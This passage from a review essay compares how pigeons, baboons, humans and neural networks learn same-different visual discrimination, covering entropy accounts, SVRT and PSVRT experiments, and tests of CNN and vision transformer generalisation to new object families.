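H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Sixteen identical icons form one type with a share of 1, so the entropy is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Sixteen different icons each have a share of 1/16, so H = 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits. Two different icons each have a share of ½, so H = 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 bit. Entropy also depends on how evenly the types occur. A display with 13 copies of one icon and one each of three others has 0.99 bits, whereas a display with four copies each of four icons has 2 bits. The pigeons responded to this difference even though both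 displays contain four types. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* reports that entropy accounted for 85% of the variation in responses between kinds of display, compared with 70% for the number of icon types.

A grid of identical icons is also a regular texture, so the birds may have been responding to the texture rather than to sameness. Young and Wasserman report in *Conclusions* that they tested this by shifting each icon a few pixels at random. The shifts made the same and different displays nearly identical in spatial frequency, a measure of how regularly a pattern repeats, but did not affect the birds' performance.

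The entropy account also predicts that a pigeon that has learned to tell 0 bits from 4 should answer "same" to two different icons, because their entropy of 1 bit is closer to 0 than to 4. A pigeon that compared individual icons would have no reason to make this mistake. Young, Wasserman and Garner tested displays of 2 to 16 icons in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination of Same From Different Visual Displays*. The number of icons did not affect accuracy when the icons were identical. When the icons were different, pigeons answered "same" more often as the number of icons decreased, and did so consistently when there were only two.

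Baboons also did worse with fewer icons, but their errors differed from the pigeons'. When Wasserman, Young and Fagot reduced the displays to two or four icons (*Effects of number of items on the baboon's discrimination of same from different visual displays*), the baboons responded indiscriminately and strongly preferred one position on the screen. This fits the idea that same and different displays differ too little in entropy when they contain few icons. But it is weaker evidence than the pigeons' systematic error, because an animal might prefer one position whenever a task becomes too hard.

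Most people behaved differently from pigeons and baboons. In the experiments that Young and Wasserman review, 80% of human participants answered "different" for nearly any display that wasn't completely uniform, while the other 20% gave graded answers like the pigeons'. When training required participants to distinguish between levels of variety, their answers also followed entropy. But about half of them seemed to use relative entropy, which is the entropy divided by the highest value possible for that number of items. Two different icons then score 1, as do sixteen different icons, so this rule still works for small displays. Castro, Young and Wasserman also found striking individual differences in *Effects of number of items and visual display variability on same-different discrimination behavior*, with some people responding as pigeons and baboons do.

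Pigeons may still be comparing icons. Applying the formula requires sorting icons into types, which already involves judging which ones are alike. A bird might instead estimate variety more crudely, for example from how widely colours and shapes vary across the display. The behavioural results fit either possibility.

### Objections from two-item displays

Katz, Wright and Bodily argue in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* that experiments showing many items at once do not test the same/different concept at all. Repeated items let an animal use entropy or look for the odd one out. An animal that really judges whether objects differ should be able to do so with just two.

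Oddity does seem to matter in some experiments. Robert Cook and colleagues showed pigeons large arrays that were either uniform or contained a region of different elements. The birds easily learned to tell the two kinds apart, although they differed by less than 1 bit, a smaller gap than the one Young and Wasserman's pigeons failed to use. In a related task with a single odd item, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.3% to 74.7% as the number of positions fell from six to four to three, which made the odd item stand out less. Pigeons evidently don't use one rule for all such tasks, and what they learn depends on what is easy to learn from the training displays.

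Pigeons can also learn with two items. Blaisdell and Cook, in *Two-item same–different concept learning in pigeons*, report that six birds learned to choose between two pairs of coloured shapes on a touch screen. Katz and colleagues object that the screen held four shapes, that the birds did worse on new stimuli than on familiar ones, and that some of the test colours may not have been new. In their own procedure, the animal sees one pair of pictures and a white rectangle, and touches the lower picture if the two match or the rectangle if they don't. They trained pigeons on sets of 8 to 1,024 pictures and count pigeons among the species that transfer the relation to new items. Wasserman, Frank and Young, in *Stimulus control by same-versus-different relations among multiple visual stimuli*, also found discrimination with two items, though it was much stronger with six or more.

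These successes show that pigeons aren't limited to the rule they learned from 16 icons, but the birds could still be using entropy. A two-item display has an entropy of 0 bits if the items match and 1 bit if they differ, so any cutoff between those values gives the right answer for every pair.

Displays with four items can distinguish matching by entropy from matching by a categorical same/different relation. In *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013) trained eight baboons and eight people to match a set of four shapes to another set with the same relation, so that AAAA went with BBBB and not with CDEF. They then showed mixed sets. AAAB has an entropy of 0.81 bits, closer to the 0 bits of a uniform set than to the 2 bits of four different shapes. A subject that matched by the nearest entropy would treat AAAB as "same"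 and have no preference either way on AABB, which has 1 bit. Baboons and people matched both AAAB and AABB to "different" more often than chance, although they were at chance on AAAB when the odd shape came first or last.

Flemming and colleagues conclude that both species sort relations into categories. The result is good evidence against matching by the nearest entropy, but it doesn't rule out that the baboons used an entropy cutoff. They had recently learned to match pairs, and a "different" pair has an entropy of 1 bit. If that training had left them with a cutoff below 0.81 bits, they would have chosen "different" for the mixed sets without using categories.

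## Tests on new objects and new families of objects

Test images can have three degrees of novelty. They may show training objects in new positions, held-out objects from the training family, or objects from a family absent from training. Papers call success at any of these levels "generalisation", but success at each excludes different rules that the network might be using.

| Test images | Rules that should fail | Rules that can still pass |
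|---|---|---|
| Old objects in new positions | Storing whole images | Storing pairs of objects, or comparing any feature or pixel |
| New objects from a known family | Storing pairs of objects | Comparing a few features that vary within this family, such as corners or colours |
| Objects from a new family | Comparing features that don't vary in the new family | Pixel overlap, or a loose threshold on overall similarity |

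If every "same" pair consists of exact copies, a network can pass at all three levels by measuring pixel overlap. Success on a new family of objects is therefore no evidence against this shortcut, however unusual the objects are.

### Training on twenty shapes

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), Baker, Garrigan and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on two CNNs pretrained on ImageNet. They made 20 smooth closed shapes by moving ten points on a circle inwards or outwards and drawing a curve through them. They then generated 20,000 images in which each shape could appear anywhere and in any of ten sizes. Two copies of one shape could therefore differ in size, so the right answer depended on shape rather than exact pixels.

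AlexNet, an early CNN with few layers, scored 82% on the old shapes in new positions and 58% on new shapes made in the same way. It scored 50% on pairs of rectangles, which counted as the same if they had the same proportions, because it labelled every pair "same". ResNet-50 hardly learned the task. It scored 56% on the old shapes after 70 passes through the training images, then 45% on new shapes and 50% on rectangles.

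Twenty shapes form only 210 pairs, 20 identical and 190 different, so AlexNet could have done well on the old shapes by learning which combinations of features went with which label. Baker and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. AlexNet's 58% accuracy on the new shapes is weak evidence that it learned anything more, because a network that guessed would get at least 35 of the 60 test images right about one time in eight.

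Six undergraduates who didn't know the purpose of the experiment learned from 150 of the same images. Each image appeared for half a second, and the participants then heard whether they had chosen the right category. They were about 90% correct by the second block of 50 images, and their accuracy did not drop significantly on new shapes or on rectangles. The comparison shows that 20 shapes are enough for a learner who already has a concept of sameness. It doesn't show that a network must start with one, because training on more shapes might have made memorising pairs a worse solution than comparing them.

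The variety of training objects seems to matter. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on different numbers of random curves, and report that high out-of-distribution accuracy required at least 1,024 different curves and 25,600 images. Baker and colleagues trained their networks on almost as many images but only 20 shapes. Although their result is good evidence that AlexNet had not learned sameness from those shapes, it is weak evidence of what AlexNet would learn from a thousand shapes.

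A built-in comparison step did not solve the problem either. *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties* (Kellman, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tested a twin network, which processes the objects in AlexNet sub-networks and then compares the results. The objects varied in colour, texture and shape, and one of these properties was irrelevant in each condition. When the test used new values of the properties from training, such as new colours, the network scored at most 62%, while people scored about 80%. The network failed at the second level of novelty, so the failure does not require an unusual family of objects.

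### Altered versions of problem 1

Puebla and Bowers (2022) studied networks that had already passed the second level. ResNet-50 could learn problem 1 of the SVRT and classify new random curves, so they kept the rule and changed the objects. They used nine altered versions in their main tests and four harder ones. They later summarised that the CNNs did well on images that superficially resembled the training curves, such as irregular polygons, and failed on images that didn't, such as arrows. Gupta and colleagues report that even a 152-layer ResNet was at chance on one version, called Lines.

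The versions differ a great deal in how far they depart from random curves, and also in how much the two objects in a "different" pair differ from each other:

| Version | Objects | How a "different" pair differs |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, Regular, Open, Wider, Filled, Random Colour | Polygons drawn in various ways | Two different polygons |
| Scrambled | Regular polygons | The pieces of one polygon are displaced |
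| Arrows | A line with one or two triangular heads | The arrangement of the line and heads |
| Lines | Two open squares joined into one line | Mirror images |
| Rectangles | Rectangles | Height or width |
| Straight Lines | Lines with the same tilt | Length |
| Connected Squares | Two squares joined at a corner | Mirror images |
| Connected Circles | A small and a big circle, joined | Which circle is on top |

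Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with ten training runs for each network. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 28,000 images of problem 1 and tested it on 11,200 images of each version. The network scored 99.0% on new random curves and averaged 68.9% on the thirteen altered versions. It exceeded 90% only on Irregular and Open. Drawing the irregular polygons with two-pixel lines instead of one-pixel lines was enough to bring its accuracy below 90%.

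They argue that a relation between objects should not depend on how the objects look. In an interview with Nautilus, Puebla said, "Once you grasp a relation, you can apply it to whatever comes to you." Near-perfect scores on problem 1 can't establish that a network has learned sameness, because the same network loses most of its advantage over guessing when the shapes change.

These failures may not prove that the network doesn't represent sameness. A network must encode each object before comparing the encodings, and a thicker line could disrupt the encoding. Similarly, someone who can't make out two words in poor light may still know what it means for words to be identical. A drop in performance on a new family of objects shows that the whole process depends on appearance, but it doesn't show which step failed.

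In 2022, Puebla and Bowers fed the two objects into separate channels of a network, so that it did not have to find them in the image. Generalisation improved but remained far from perfect. They then tested object-centric networks, whose attention mechanisms isolate individual objects. In a first set of tests, reported in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), several of these networks did better than ResNet-50 on the versions of the task that were hardest for it, but none did well on every version.

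The larger 2024 experiment gave a similar result. The best of six networks was GAMR, which attends to one relevant location after another and stores what it finds in a memory. It averaged 79.8% on the altered versions, and the worst network averaged 67.2%. Maps of which pixels influenced the answers showed that most of these networks relied mainly on the objects rather than the background, so a failure to locate the objects is probably not the main problem. GAMR did worst on filled polygons, where a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer did well. Puebla and Bowers conclude that performance depended on the objects' surface features. That fits the errors better than a general inability to compare, which would presumably have affected both networks on the same images.

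Training on more families did not remove the dependence. Puebla and Bowers trained ResNet-50, GAMR and the vision transformer on problem 1 and eight altered versions of it, then tested them on four new versions (Rectangles, Straight Lines, Connected Squares and Connected Circles). All three did clearly worse on the new versions than on those from training. But the new versions also contain the subtlest differences, so the models had to handle both new objects and "different" pairs whose two objects are nearly alike.

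### Transfer between four families

The main evidence on the other side comes from Tartaglini and colleagues, who used four families of objects: random curves, handwritten characters, shapes with colour and texture, and photographs of objects on a white background. They fine-tuned a separate network on each family, using the split of 1,200, 300 and 100 objects described earlier, and tested each network on all four. Two objects counted as the same only if they were pixel-by-pixel copies.

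The table gives the median accuracy of a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer over five training runs. The bold figures on the diagonal are for held-out objects from the family used in fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Curves | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | **99.6%** | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | **99.4%** | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | **100%** | 100% |
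| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | **100%** |

An appendix repeats the table with small differences, the largest being 99.7% instead of 91.2% for a network fine-tuned on characters and tested on photographs. In both tables, a network fine-tuned only on black curves judged photographs almost perfectly, but one fine-tuned on photographs was at chance on curves.

The results in the first row are hard to explain by a rule that only works on curves, since neither stored pairs of curves nor a feature found only in curves would help with photographs of household objects. They are also much better than the results of ImageNet-pretrained networks in the same experiment. ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 scored 84.8% on held-out curves and between 57% and 63% on the other three families, which agrees with Puebla and Bowers's findings.

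The network in the third row, fine-tuned on coloured shapes, scored 100% on photographs, but its result on the curves shows that it had not learned a fully general sameness relation. A test on photographs alone would have missed this. In the coloured shapes, a "different" pair differed in colour, texture and shape all at once, so the network could learn the task by comparing colours. That rule also works on most photographs, but it fails on the black curves because any two of them match in colour. A network following it would answer "same" to every pair of curves and score exactly 50%. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this explanation directly with objects that matched in some of these properties but not in others.

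We can therefore learn about the training family, as well as the network, from one-way transfer. Random curves have few properties to compare except shape, so a rule learned on them has to use shape, which also separates most pairs in the other families. A rule learned on photographs may instead use whatever property is easiest to compare there. The two networks have the same architecture and pretraining, so these can't explain why only one of them transfers.

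A network that scores 50% on a new family of objects may still detect some difference between "same" and "different" pairs. The network outputs a number for each pair and answers "same" if the number exceeds a threshold. If all the numbers for the new family are above the threshold, it will answer "same" every time, even if identical pairs still get higher numbers than different ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this ordering independently of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "same" pair gets a higher number than a randomly chosen "different" pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

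The network fine-tuned on characters had an accuracy of 55.3% on curves but an AUC of 0.93. A CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs had an accuracy of 50.1% on curves and an AUC of 0.83. These networks had learned something that distinguishes identical from different curves, but applied the wrong threshold. The vision transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes had an AUC of only 0.62 on curves, so a wrong threshold alone does not explain its failure. The vision transformer fine-tuned on curves had an AUC that rounded to 1.00 on all four families.

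High accuracy on several new families can also come from a crude rule. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of network on squares of random noise, hoping to force it to compare individual pixels and so learn a rule that works on any exact copy. The network scored 97.1% on coloured shapes and 96.9% on photographs, but only 65.1% on characters and 50.3% on curves. They suspect that it compared a small region of each object, perhaps two adjacent pixels in a corner. Like the patch rules for random patterns, this usually works for noise or texture, but with thin curves the region is likely to be blank in both objects, whether or not the curves match.

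Networks trained on noise transfer to photographs at nearly 97%, and networks trained on curves do so at 96.7%, but the two results may have quite different causes. A new family is a good test for a suspected rule only if the rule would fail on it, and no general measure of visual distance between families can show whether it would. Photographs look nothing like noise, yet they are a poor test for a network that may be comparing small patches. Curves are a good test for patch and colour comparison, but a network trained on curves needs a different test, since any rule it has learned already works on them.

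A median of five runs also hides variation between the runs. Four of the five runs of the curve-trained transformer generalised almost perfectly, while one did much worse on all three new families. For a CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on characters, two of the five runs did much worse. The networks in each set of five had the same initial weights and training data, and differed only in the order in which they saw the images. Claims about learning abstract sameness therefore have to be about a particular trained network, rather than an architecture with a given training set.

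### The same failures, explained in two ways

Both groups tested a curve-trained CLIP transformer on the altered versions of problem 1, and their results largely agree. In Tartaglini and colleagues' tests, its AUC was perfect or almost perfect on seven of the nine main versions, all except Lines and Arrows, but it did poorly on the four harder ones. Puebla and Bowers found an average accuracy of 72.7% over all thirteen, with low scores on seven. They wrote that this cast "serious doubts" on the claim that such networks learn a generalisable relation. Tartaglini and colleagues think the network does have a general relation, but with a looser standard of sameness than the test requires.

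Tartaglini and colleagues' best evidence concerns mirror images. The network labelled every pair in Lines "same", and the objects in the "different" pairs there are reflections of each other. So the researchers made new test images in which every "different" pair consisted of an object and its mirror image. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on curves, from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographs. The network labelled more than 98% of the character and photograph pairs "same". It was evidently largely insensitive to reflection, even on families where it otherwise did very well. The researchers suggest that pretraining could be responsible, because developers often flip training images horizontally to add variety.

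For Rectangles and Straight Lines, they propose that the network answers "same" whenever its internal representations of two objects are similar enough. Two random curves usually have very different representations, so a lenient threshold works well in training, but two rectangles that differ only slightly in height may be similar enough to pass it. To check this, they calculated the average similarity between the representations of different objects in each version. The network did badly on all five versions with a higher average than Wider, and well on the others apart from Arrows. On Rectangles, it labelled nearly all pairs "same" but still gave identical pairs a somewhat higher average score for "same" than different pairs, 3.82 against 3.45. On Connected Squares the averages were 3.73 and 3.76, so the scores did not usefully distinguish identical pairs from different ones.

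This explanation fits what the network could have learned. Its training images contained exact copies and unrelated curves, with nothing in between. Three rules give the right answer on nearly all of them: "same if one object is a copy of the other", "same if one is a copy or a mirror image" and "same if the two are very similar". The network therefore had no way to learn that the first was intended. If the explanation is right, the errors on Lines come from which differences the network ignores and how close a match it requires, and they don't show that it fails to compare the objects.

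One reason for caution is that Arrows doesn't fit this account, since the arrows were not unusually similar to one another. Tartaglini and colleagues explain that version separately, for example by symbols that overlap or lie too close together. An account that needs a new explanation for each failure is harder to refute than one that predicted them. The second reason is that passing a similarity threshold is not the same as being identical, which was also true for the bitmap subtractor that allows for noise. If abstract sameness in the stated respect means an exact match up to translation, the network does not represent it.

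Neither paper reports how people perform on these thirteen versions. In *Mind the Gap*, Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024) show examples of Rectangles and Straight Lines that they think might be difficult even for people. If they are right, networks fail on these versions partly because the differences are hard to detect. A better test would pair random curves with copies that differ only in one small bend, so that the difference is small but the family is still familiar. Poor results would support the loose-threshold explanation, while good results would mean that the failure on rectangles was due at least partly to something about rectangles.

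### A rule that works on every family

One network in Puebla and Bowers' experiments did generalise perfectly. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) receives the two objects in separate images, one after the other, and compares its encodings of them with a dot product. Its inventors had trained it on a small set of icons and concluded that it could learn abstract rules. When Puebla and Bowers placed each random curve in the centre of its image, ESBN learned the task in fewer than 20 passes through the data and then made no errors on any of the altered versions. When they placed the curves at random positions, it could not learn the task at all.

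They then showed the trained network two copies of an image of random noise and inverted some of the pixels in one copy. Inverting a single pixel lowered the network's estimated probability of "same" from almost 1 to almost 0. Training had also left the image encoder unchanged, so the network had learned only how to use a built-in comparison of whole images.

ESBN is close to a real example of the exact bitmap subtractor. Its rule has a very wide scope and no tolerance. Puebla and Bowers classify the rule as a shortcut because they want to measure sameness of objects wherever they appear. In 2023, they wrote that they would expect an abstract representation to produce high accuracy across all the test sets. ESBN also achieves this on centred images, so high accuracy across the test sets can at most be a necessary condition for an abstract representation.

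### Photorealistic objects

A test can rule out pixel comparison only if the objects in a "same" pair are not exact copies of each other. Tartaglini and colleagues used a 3D modelling program to make 1,024 images, each showing two objects on a table. They used 16 objects, including a rubber duck and a mug, and turned each one by a random angle around its vertical axis, which changes how eleven of them look. Lighting and distance also varied between the two objects, one could partly hide the other, and the two never matched pixel for pixel. The researchers gave the networks no further training.

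The main text gives a median accuracy of 80–90% for the CLIP-pretrained transformers, and the conclusion gives up to 95% for the one fine-tuned on curves. The appendix has only a bar chart without exact values, but it shows that performance changed little when both objects had the same rotation. CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 networks did not generalise reliably to these images, although they had done fairly well on the flat families. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the ResNets may rely on pixel-level rules.

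The result rules out exact pixel overlap as the transformers' only method. It is surprising because every "same" pair in their fine-tuning was an exact copy. A loose standard of similarity, which caused errors on Rectangles, would help here.

But the test does not show that the networks compared shapes. The 16 objects differ in colour and texture as well as shape, and the images contain only 16 different combinations of unlike objects. A network could tell a duck from a mug by average colour at nearly any angle. The transformers fine-tuned on coloured shapes and on photographs also did well on the 3D objects despite being at chance on curves, so success on the 3D images evidently doesn't require the ability to judge curves. Different objects with matching colours and materials would make a more demanding test.

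### What pretraining may already have supplied

All these transformers were pretrained on CLIP's 400 million captioned images. A family of objects that is new in fine-tuning may therefore have appeared in pretraining. Photographs of household objects almost certainly did, and handwriting and computer-generated scenes probably did too. Some captions may also contain phrases such as "two of" or "the same", which would have trained the networks directly on the relation. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), which analyses the internal workings of such networks, points out that it is difficult to tell true generalisation from memorisation when the training data are opaque.

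Pretraining affects how well a network generalizes to new families of objects. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on curves scored 95.4% on held-out curves, only slightly below a CLIP network with the same architecture and fine-tuning data. On the other three families, it scored between 58% and 66%, while the CLIP network scored at least 96.7%. CLIP's pretraining images were far more numerous and diverse than ImageNet's and had captions instead of category labels, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences was responsible.

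The objection could mean that pretraining supplied only good representations of many kinds of object, or that it also supplied a way to compare them. Tartaglini and colleagues provide some evidence from a simpler experiment, in which they left the weights of the CLIP transformer unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. On held-out objects from the family it was trained on, the classifier scored 82% for curves, 94% for characters and practically 100% for coloured shapes and photographs. So CLIP's representations already contained information that separated "same" from "different" images.

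A linear classifier could not extract a general relation from this information. When trained on curves, it scored between 51% and 56% on the other families. Only coloured shapes and photographs showed much transfer to each other. By contrast, fine-tuning all the weights on curves gave accuracies above 96% on every family. CLIP pretraining may have made a rule that works across families easy to reach, but the network learned that rule during fine-tuning. The difference between the curve-trained and photograph-trained networks supports this, because both had the same pretraining.

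Pretraining exposure is less of a concern when the test objects are random curves, because no pretraining collection could have contained those particular curves. But transformers trained on other families performed worst on random curves, and the strongest transfer results were on the families that pretraining most likely covered.

Results from networks without pretraining avoid the objection. Kolner and colleagues built a network that takes 15 "glimpses" of an image, each at a point that stands out from its surroundings. It uses similarities between the glimpses' contents to decide how to combine information about their locations. They trained it from scratch on problem 1 and tested it on the thirteen altered versions. The network averaged 89.6%, against 71.2% for ResNet in their comparison, and was noticeably weaker only on Straight Lines and Rectangles.

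This is well above the 72.7% of the CLIP transformer, although the network was trained only on random curves. Broad transfer therefore does not require pretraining. However, the network was designed so that comparisons between parts of the image control the rest of the processing. Without the glimpses, the same downstream network averaged 66.2%. With the glimpses but an ordinary transformer in place of the specialised module, the average was 76.3%. Much of the ability to generalise thus came from the design rather than from pretraining or the training images.

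### Leaving out one family at a time

Gupta and colleagues applied the meta-learning described earlier to a six-layer CNN, without pretraining or a specialised architecture. At each step, the network adjusts its weights using 4 to 10 labelled practice images from one family, and the loss is computed on three other images from that family. A feature that helps only with particular practice images doesn't reduce this loss, so the procedure favours features that carry over to other images.

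They trained the network on nine of the ten families (problem 1 and the nine main altered versions) and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. Accuracy was about 95% or higher on seven families. It was lower on Arrows, Lines and Scrambled, but consistently above chance even on Lines, the worst of the three. Ordinary ResNets had also been least accurate on these three.

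The seven successes are less independent than they look, because Irregular, Regular, Open, Wider, Filled and Random Colour all consist of polygons generated by nearly the same procedure. When Gupta and colleagues left out Wider, the network still trained on polygons that differed from it only in having thinner lines. For many purposes, this is closer to a test on new objects from a known family than to a test on a new family. Accuracy dropped on Arrows and Lines, neither of which resembles another dataset that closely. The result on problem 1 is more persuasive, because smooth random curves differ more from polygons.

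Scrambled is also difficult to interpret because its "different" pairs contain a polygon with displaced pieces. A network that saw this version in training could learn to look for a broken outline without comparing the two objects. That may be why a two-layer CNN with ordinary training reached 99% on Scrambled but was close to chance on most other versions. Gupta and colleagues propose instead that shallow networks detect Scrambled's straight, right-angled lines. If either explanation is right, a network trained on several families at once might use different rules for different families.

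If the researchers followed the same procedure in the final tests as in training, the network adjusted its weights on ten labelled practice images of the left-out family before they scored it. Ten images are far too few to teach a CNN the task from scratch, but they might be enough to correct a threshold, which several of Tartaglini and colleagues' networks would have needed to turn a high AUC into high accuracy. In that case, meta-learning and ordinary fine-tuning would differ partly because only the meta-learned network was recalibrated on the new family. A fair comparison would give both networks the same ten images.

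## Tests that change or oppose visual cues

Testing a network on a new family of objects changes nearly everything about the images at once, so researchers can rarely tell which change caused a failure. They can learn more by changing one property at a time and predicting how each change should affect the network's answer.

### When the answer should stay and when it should flip

Suppose a network correctly labels two identical objects "same". If it represents sameness in a stated respect, its answer should stay fixed when something irrelevant to that respect changes, and flip when something relevant changes. The table shows the right answers after someone alters one of two identical, irregular objects:

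| Change to one object | Exact copy | Same shape | Same colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved elsewhere | Same | Same | Same |
| Turned by 90 degrees | Different | Same | Same |
| Recoloured | Different | Same | Different |
| One corner bent | Different | Different | Same |

An invariance test makes only irrelevant changes, so a system that answers "same" to every image passes it perfectly. The curve-trained CLIP transformer labelled nearly every pair of rectangles "same", so it would have passed almost any invariance test on rectangles.

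Making only relevant changes is also not enough. A program could count the black pixels in an image and answer "same" if the total is even. Two identical black drawings always have an even total, so the program is right about every identical pair. Changing one pixel in one drawing makes the total odd, and the answer flips as it should. But a speck of dirt in the background also flips the answer, and changing two pixels in a drawing may not. A good test therefore needs several relevant changes and several irrelevant ones.

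In a cue-conflict test, two cues support opposite answers, as when two objects match in colour but not in shape. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a similar test for robots that carry out instructions. In the training data, the instructed task T is correlated with an irrelevant visual cue Z. A robot has learned a shortcut if its behaviour depends strongly on Z and comparatively little on T. The test pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for another and measures how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue.

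The same-different task has only two answers, so on images where a visual cue points to the wrong answer, every error agrees with the cue, even if the network is guessing. Accuracy far below 50% on these images would be good evidence that the network uses the cue, but accuracy near 50% would not be.

### Random patterns with two sets of labels

The SVRT is poorly suited to controlled changes because its problems differ in more than their rules. Problem 1 has two shapes per image and problem 9 has three. In problem 15, the category depends on whether four shapes are identical. In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning* (2021), Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues suspect that networks solve this problem without comparing the shapes, because identical shapes form a square and different ones form a trapezoid.

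Kim and colleagues designed the parametric SVRT (PSVRT) to avoid such differences. Its images contain square patterns of random black and white cells on a blank background, and each image has a label for each of two tasks. In the same-different task, an image is "same" if at least two of its patterns are identical. In the spatial task, the label is whether the patterns are arranged more horizontally or more vertically. The image generator sets both labels at random before drawing, so neither label predicts the other. Because both tasks use the same images, the images can't be the reason if a network learns one task more easily.

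The researchers could also vary the size of the patterns, the size of the image and the number of patterns separately. For each setting, they trained a four-layer CNN from scratch ten times, on 20 million images each time. They reasoned that a network that learns the rule should do so about equally easily at every setting, whereas one that memorises examples should have more difficulty as the images become more varied. They measured the area under the learning curve, which is accuracy averaged over training. It is close to 1 if the network reaches high accuracy early and 0.5 if it never learns.

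On the spatial task, accuracy began rising immediately and quickly approached 100% in every run at every setting. On the same-different task, accuracy either stayed at chance throughout training or jumped suddenly partway through.

| What varied | Range | Effect on the same-different task |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern size | 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 cells | No clear effect |
| Image size | 30 × 30 to 180 × 180 pixels | Lower accuracy in runs that learned; above 60 pixels, more than half of the runs never learned |
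| Number of patterns | 2 to 6 | Lower accuracy in runs that learned |

Among the runs that learned, the area under the curve fell from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the image size or the number of patterns increased. Networks with more filters or twice as many convolutional layers reached higher accuracy when they learned, but they more often failed to learn.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the CNNs had memorised arrangements of patterns instead of learning the rule, probably using subtraction templates. If so, image size would matter so much because larger images allow many more arrangements. By a rough calculation, two 4 × 4 patterns with at least one pixel between them can have about 1,400 different relative placements in a 30-pixel image and about 62,000 in a 180-pixel image. If each placement needs its own template, the network needs about 45 times as many templates for the larger image. Larger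 patterns would not increase the number of templates in this way.

Accuracy declined as the number of patterns increased, which fits the template account less well. Kim and colleagues had expected a negligible effect, because a template for one placement works however many other patterns there are. An image with six patterns contains 15 pairs to check, instead of the one pair in an image with two, which might make the task harder for any method.

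The spatial task is also an imperfect control. A network can solve it from the rough positions of the patterns, whereas the same-different task requires information about the individual cells. The comparison shows that the images weren't too difficult, but it doesn't show that the network struggled because the relation is abstract. A network learning a general way to compare patterns might also take longer to train if the patterns could appear in more places.

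The PSVRT program generated new images throughout training, and Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on those instead of on a held-out set. A network therefore could not reach high accuracy by storing whole images, but it had often seen the patterns in them before. There are only 65,536 different 4 × 4 patterns. If half of the 20 million images show an identical pair, each pattern appears in such a pair about 150 times on average, usually in different places. The patterns would have to be much larger for repeats to be so rare that training accuracy measured performance on new objects.

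The experiment also barely tests sensitivity to small differences. Among randomly chosen pairs of different 4 × 4 patterns, only about one in 480 differs in one or two cells, so a network could ignore such differences and still reach nearly perfect accuracy.

### Separating the objects in advance

Kim and colleagues suspected that the CNNs had trouble separating the objects, not comparing them. To test this, they split each image into two, each containing one of the patterns in its original position. They gave the two images to a Siamese network, in which two copies of one CNN each process one image and a classifier receives both outputs.

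The Siamese network had almost none of this difficulty and learned both tasks within 5 million images at every image size. In informal experiments, even versions with a single convolutional layer learned the same-different task much faster than the ordinary CNN. In the main experiment, the Siamese network used the same convolutional layers as the ordinary CNN, so the ordinary CNN's failures can't be explained by those layers blurring the patterns too much to compare them.

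The Siamese network's success is good evidence that a network without feedback can learn to compare two patterns in varying positions once they are separate. It is much weaker evidence about how a visual system might separate them, because the experimenters did the separating. Vaishnav and colleagues therefore describe the split images as an "oracle" for attention and for grouping features into objects, and Kim and colleagues don't present the network as a solution to visual reasoning. The network also wasn't tested on held-out patterns, so its success doesn't show that it could compare arbitrary pairs.

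They contrasted it with a relation network, which adds a module that compares every pair of locations in a CNN's output. A location may cover half a pattern, two patterns or only background, so it doesn't necessarily correspond to an object. The relation network had the same trouble with larger images as the ordinary CNN, and it never learned in the largest ones.

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues used objects with two shapes and six colours. They trained the relation network on 11 of the 12 combinations and tested it on images with the twelfth. For example, it might have to judge cyan squares after training that included cyan circles and green squares. Average training accuracy rose to about 90%, but accuracy on the held-out combinations stayed at chance. This is more direct evidence of memorisation than the PSVRT learning curves. But 11 training objects, like the 20 shapes that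 Baker and colleagues used, are unusually easy to memorise, so the result may not apply to networks trained on more varied objects.

### Whether slow learning shows inability

Kim and colleagues concluded that visual reasoning probably needs feedback. Funke and colleagues replied that poor or slow learning in one kind of network, under one training procedure, can't establish this. Their pretrained ResNet-50 has no feedback but far more layers than the earlier CNNs. It exceeded 90% on every SVRT problem with 28,000 training images per problem, whereas Kim and colleagues had used a million.

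With only 1,000 training images, accuracy was lower on same-different problems than on spatial ones. Funke and colleagues passed 28,000 images through the network 10 times, 1,000 images 280 times or 100 images 2,800 times. Each condition therefore had 280,000 presentations, and the smaller sets reduced the variety of images without reducing the amount of training. Starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones also lowered accuracy more on same-different problems than on spatial ones, where it dropped only slightly on all but one problem.

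Funke and colleagues did not deny that same-different problems are harder for these networks to learn, but they objected to the explanation. The same problems might also be harder for an inexperienced human visual system. Brains and CNNs differ in many ways besides feedback, and small changes to a network's size or learning algorithm can make a task much easier to learn. The Siamese network shows at most that separating the objects is sufficient for learning, not that it is necessary. Even the distinction between networks with and without feedback isn't sharp, since a network that feeds its output back a fixed number of times is equivalent to a deeper network without feedback.

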